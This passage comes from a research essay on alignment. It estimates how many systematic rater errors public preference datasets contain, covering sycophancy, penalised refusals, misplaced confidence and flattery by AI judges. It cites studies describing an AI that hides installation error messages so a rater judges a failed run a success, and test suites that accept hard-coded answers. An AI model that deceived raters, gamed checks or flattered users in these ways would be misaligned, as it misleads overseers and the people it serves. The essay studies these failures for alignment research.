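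A more informative version would start with a model that accepts perhaps a third of wrong answers, so that the rate could rise or fall. Researchers could then separately vary the number of training problems and how often agreement is rewarded more than honesty. If the model switched after a certain number of rewarded errors, whatever their share, that would support the Bayesian count, whereas a switch only above a certain share would better fit training to a tolerance.

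## How many systematic errors feedback datasets contain

Public preference datasets have no labels for conflict pairs, so any count is an estimate. The available audits measure related things, such as how often raters pick the flattering answer or how often a reward model's preferences differ from theirs. Estimating a count from those measurements requires several assumptions, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The estimate is still precise enough to be useful, because the break-even count varies by a factor of 100 between a gap in description length of 100 bits and one of 10,000.

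### Why disagreement is not an error rate

The rate at which raters disagree with each other is easy to measure but is a poor guide to systematic errors, because raters who always preferred the Luganville answer would never disagree about it. If two raters each pick the worse response 25% of the time and share no misconceptions, they disagree on 37.5% of comparisons. Suppose instead that 10% of the comparisons are conflict pairs, on which each rater picks the worse response 75% of the time. The raters still disagree on 37.5% of comparisons, but a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 10,000 conflict pairs, about eight times the noisy break-even count for a 1,000-bit gap.

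Some disagreement between raters is only a difference of taste. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to describe how paired responses differ, using a short list of features such as "uses emojis", and measured which features predicted raters' choices. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, most annotators preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If everyone always followed their taste, two random annotators would disagree, without either being wrong, on about 30% of the pairs that differed only in this way.

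The share of labels that a reward model fails to reproduce is no better a measure of systematic errors. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and an open reward model trained on it. The model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, or about 42,000. But systematic errors are predictable, so a reward model can learn to reproduce them, and many should be among the other 74%.

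The resisted labels look more like slips. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which response was more helpful or harmless. Where it found a difference, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched their label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted their label both times. When two models contradict a label, the rater may well have slipped, although both models could also be making the same mistake. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in these two qualities in 73% of all pairs, so raters may often have been close to guessing.

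The slip rate can be estimated from how accurately the best models predict raters' choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features. A simple statistical model using only those features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues' best reward model reached 68.7%. These results put the slip rate near 30%, or lower if better predictors exist. The earlier noisy example, with a slip rate of 25%, is therefore much closer to real data than the consistent one.

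### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is the rater bias that researchers have measured most directly. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

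That study did not separate deserved agreement from undeserved, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena), a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. They kept the examples in which the user made a claim, and a language model judged whether the claim was valid and whether each response had agreed with something it should have challenged.

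| Dataset | Pairs graded | Only the preferred response agreed wrongly | Only the other response agreed wrongly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,064 | 8.8% | 6.4% | 2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.1 points |

The break-even formula counts labels in the first percentage column towards approval and labels in the second towards goodness, so only the difference between them matters. Raters chose the wrongly agreeing response about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The difference in Community Alignment is about 33 labels, which chance alone could easily produce.

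These differences could be too high. When three of the researchers checked 299 responses by hand, the grader had flagged every response that at least two of them flagged, plus 24 others. Raters like deserved agreement, so a grader that sometimes mistakes it for undeserved agreement will count some correct labels as errors. A response that wrongly agrees can also be the better of the two for other reasons.

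The averages could also hide errors, because the bias depends on the situation. When the user's claim was invalid and concerned morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable response 23.4 points more often than the less agreeable one. When the claim was invalid but the user seemed open to correction, they chose it 3.5 points less often. These cases partly offset each other in an average, but an approval target that represented the pattern would favour the worse response in the first kind of case and not in the second.

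### Misplaced confidence and unwelcome refusals

Raters in HH-RLHF also marked down responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Movva and colleagues found that the two responses differed in this way in 23% of pairs. After they controlled for length, the uncertain or deflecting response had a win rate 14 points lower than the direct one. Many of these choices were probably right, since deflections are often unhelpful.

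*Wrong with Confidence* found error rates of 64% for hedged answers and 40.2% for unhedged ones. If those rates applied to HH-RLHF and were independent, the hedged answer would be right and the unhedged one wrong in about 14.5% of such pairs, or 5,350 pairs. This is a rough estimate, and the least reliable one here, because many prompts in the dataset are not factual questions.

The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found in LMArena was against refusals. Refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In the clearest cases, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Voters who wanted the toxic text voted as they intended, but their choice is an error if "better" has the meaning developers usually give it.

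To test how much these labels mattered, the researchers trained a reward model on LMArena data. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%. After they reversed up to 1,000 of the labels that most strongly penalised refusals, a newly trained model scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. The LMArena data came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, so 1,000 labels are only about 0.4% of the total. A fairly small number of consistent errors can evidently control what a reward model learns about one topic. However, Movva and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset, so it is unclear whether the number or the share of errors was responsible.

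### From measurements to a count

The earlier break-even counts for noisy raters assume that 75% of the labels on conflict pairs follow approval. A hundred conflict pairs then give a surplus of 50 labels for approval, so doubling a measured surplus gives the equivalent number of conflict pairs. In HH-RLHF, about 36% of the sampled examples contained a claim. If that holds for the whole dataset, about 58,000 pairs contain a claim, and a difference of 2.3 points among them is a surplus of 1,340 labels, equivalent to about 2,700 conflict pairs.

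Every count in this table is an estimate, and the last column gives its main assumption.

| Dataset and size | Kind of error | Conflict pairs | Share of dataset | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Undeserved agreement | 2,700 | 1.7% | The sample contained 50,000 examples and is typical of the whole |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Misplaced confidence | 1,500 | 0.9% | The 14.5% figure applies, and raters favour the direct answer as much when it is wrong |
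| LMArena, about 240,000 | Undeserved agreement | 2,450 | 1.0% | The sample contained 50,000 examples and is typical of both releases |
| LMArena, about 240,000 | Rejected refusals | 1,000 | 0.4% | All 1,000 reversed labels were on conflict pairs, and 75% were errors |
| Community Alignment sample, 32,891 | Undeserved agreement | 66 | 0.2% | The difference is not due to chance |

In total, HH-RLHF has about 4,200 conflict pairs of two kinds, LMArena has about 3,450 of two kinds, and the Community Alignment sample has 66 of one kind. The next table shows which target the labels would favour at each assumed gap in bits between the targets. It includes corrected goodness, at an assumed 60 bits per rule, because two rules can easily cover two common biases.

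| Cost gap | Break-even conflict pairs | Kinds of error approval needs to beat corrected goodness | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 126 | 2 | Approval | Approval | Goodness |
| 1,000 bits | 1,262 | 17 | Corrected goodness | Corrected goodness | Goodness |
| 10,000 bits | 12,619 | 167 | Corrected goodness | Corrected goodness | Goodness |

At 100 bits, approval leads corrected goodness by only 20 bits, so rules that took slightly fewer bits would reverse the result. Its lead over plain goodness is far more secure. At 1,000 bits, the two larger datasets contain about three times as many conflict pairs as approval needs to overtake plain goodness. A slip rate of 30% instead of 25% would raise that threshold to about 1,640 pairs, and both datasets would still exceed it. The number of *kinds* of error keeps approval behind in the middle row.

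### How many kinds of error there are

Audits of reward models are the best source for listing the kinds of systematic error, but a poor one for counting errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested for five biases by rewriting responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They then compared people's choices between the versions with those of reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in about 40% of cases, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness.

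The reward models' training data contained much weaker versions of some of these preferences. In 2,500 pairs from that data, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had any, and the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. Across the five biases, the rewritten features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model's bias can therefore be much stronger than the corresponding preference in the labels, so its strength is a poor guide to how often raters erred.

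Some biases may not come from raters. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model look at high-scoring responses and guess what made them score well. Other models rewrote responses to add or remove each suspected feature, and the researchers varied the most promising guesses over further rounds. They searched 20 topics using one leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, and found 17 candidate biases in seven of the topics. Ten of these passed a final test on new prompts.

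One candidate from the search was a preference for triple spaces between words, which raters are unlikely to have taught the model. On questions about invented events, adding made-up details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which fits a human weakness better. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives the answer with the made-up details a 93% chance of being preferred.

These biases were often specific to one topic, which suggests that a wider search would find many more. Other evidence suggests that each dataset contains few systematic errors. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable signal in each of six datasets. Movva and colleagues found 47 features that predicted choices across five datasets, or about nine per dataset, and most don't look like errors. For instance, Community Alignment's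 annotators marked down responses that stressed sustainability, apparently because it was irrelevant to what users had asked.

Neither kind of evidence can rule out 17 kinds of error in a large dataset. A 60-bit rule is worth adding once the dataset contains 76 conflict pairs of its kind, which is 0.05% of HH-RLHF. A random sample of 15,000 comparisons, as in the study by Sharma and colleagues, would contain about seven of those pairs. The features that Movva and colleagues found captured only about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict. The rest could include many rare biases or just finer detail about the common ones.

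### Errors that auditors miss too

All these audits depend on someone noticing that the rater was wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI that installs software for a user. The installation fails in both runs that a rater compares, but in one of them the AI has redirected the error messages away from the screen. If the rater takes the lack of error messages as a sign of success, she prefers that run. An auditor who reads the same output will probably record her label as correct.

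The AI wrote the command that hid the messages, so it can tell the two runs apart. This makes the comparison a conflict pair. An auditor who knows no more than the rater will miss such errors.

Lang and colleagues study such raters, assuming that the rater judges sensibly given what she believes happened, apart from random slips, and that what she sees depends in a fixed way on what the AI did. They prove that training then favours the policy that looks best to her, and that if this policy is not truly the best, it must make its results look better than they are, accept worse results to make a good impression, or both. Careful judgement does not prevent this, because the problem comes from what the rater cannot see.

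*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) adds two other sources of misjudgement. A rater may see everything but be unable to assess it, as with a difficult proof, or she may be unable to say exactly how much she values each part of the result. More time and expertise would help an auditor with the proof but would not reveal a hidden error message.

The counts above are therefore probably too low overall, even if the grader's false alarms make some individual entries too high. The counts also cover only one or two kinds of error per dataset. If audits catch a third of the conflict pairs, HH-RLHF contains about 12,600 of them, almost exactly the break-even count for a 10,000-bit gap. Hidden errors are probably less common in chat, where the rater can read the whole response, than in long tasks where the AI runs commands and reports back. HH-RLHF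 and LMArena consist of conversations, so their error rates may be a poor guide to feedback on such tasks.

### Labels written by AI

Many developers now use language models to judge some or all of their comparisons. The evidence that these models make more consistent errors than human raters is stronger than the evidence that they make fewer errors. One might expect both, since a model applies the same habits every time and knows more facts than a typical crowdworker.

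AI judges did worse than people on flattery in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time. Suppose that the plainer version is always better and the AI judge picks the flattering one 80% of the time. Its labels would overcome a 1,000-bit gap after about 833 such pairs, while labels from people who split evenly would never overcome it.

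Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AI judge that Wang and colleagues used as their standard of good judgement, did better than the reward model on invented details, preferring the version that contained them only 15.6% of the time. However, they did not have people check each verdict, so a mistake that the judge made consistently could be treated as correct.

These judges are also no longer the newest models, and models differ widely in how readily they flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages in which users made doubtful claims and seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Claude 4.6 Opus wrongly agreed with 0.1% of the messages and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 69.9%. Writing a response is a different task from judging one, but the range suggests that the choice of AI judge could matter more than the choice between AI and human raters.

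The instructions given to judges also matter. From 3,602 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 that were likely to make an AI judge reward sycophancy, including empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against judges told either to emphasise or to play down each value. After 1,000 steps, undeserved agreement was about three percentage points higher with judges told to emphasise the value than with judges told to play it down. With randomly chosen values, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had looked for the values most likely to produce it.

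An error caused by one sentence in an AI judge's instructions affects every label. There are probably few kinds of these errors, which favours corrected goodness over approval when approval is much harder to learn than goodness. They are also easier to remove than a crowdworker's habits, because a developer who finds the sentence can rewrite it and relabel the whole dataset. But a judge closely related to the model being trained may miss the same things as the model, and developers have less reason to look for errors when the labels agree so closely.

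### Experts and checkable tasks

Feedback datasets may not contain many systematic errors, because developers can pay experts instead of relying on hurried crowdworkers, let raters look things up, or train on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Labels made in these ways would turn many conflict pairs into evidence for goodness.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports part of this. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed and a helpful one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers, who could not use the internet, usually preferred the helpful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Raters who know more, or who have permission to look things up, should do better on the hard ones.

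A second experiment shows how much a perfect rater could help. The researchers had a model write 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and let a reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 still picked an answer that endorsed the mistake about 75% of the time. A hypothetical reward model that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful in those cases.

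Community Alignment is further evidence that a dataset can contain few systematic errors. Its annotators showed almost no preference for undeserved agreement, although they were not experts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these annotators judged differently from visitors to a voting website because the dataset drew on people from several countries and focused on values. Datasets may also offset each other's errors. HH-RLHF's raters marked down responses that helped with violent or illegal requests, whereas LMArena's voters rewarded them, so mixing the two datasets would weaken the lesson that refusals are bad.

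The improvement would have to be large, though. HH-RLHF would need to lose about 70% of its estimated conflict pairs to fall below the break-even count for a 1,000-bit gap, and about 97% for a 100-bit gap. Experts also slip less often, which lowers the break-even count. At a slip rate of 5%, the count for a 1,000-bit gap is 262, so experts would have to eliminate about 94% of the conflict pairs. None of these studies compares experts with crowdworkers on the same responses, so it is unknown whether experts achieve a reduction close to that size.

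Checkable tasks remove errors caused by the rater's taste and ignorance, but only in what the check covers. A test suite that wrongly accepts a program with hard-coded answers does so every time, so about 15 such cases would offset a 100-bit gap, as with consistent raters. Movva and colleagues left mathematics and coding questions out of their analysis, partly because correctness might dominate raters' choices there. That is plausible, but their measurements therefore come from subjective questions, where no program can replace the rater.
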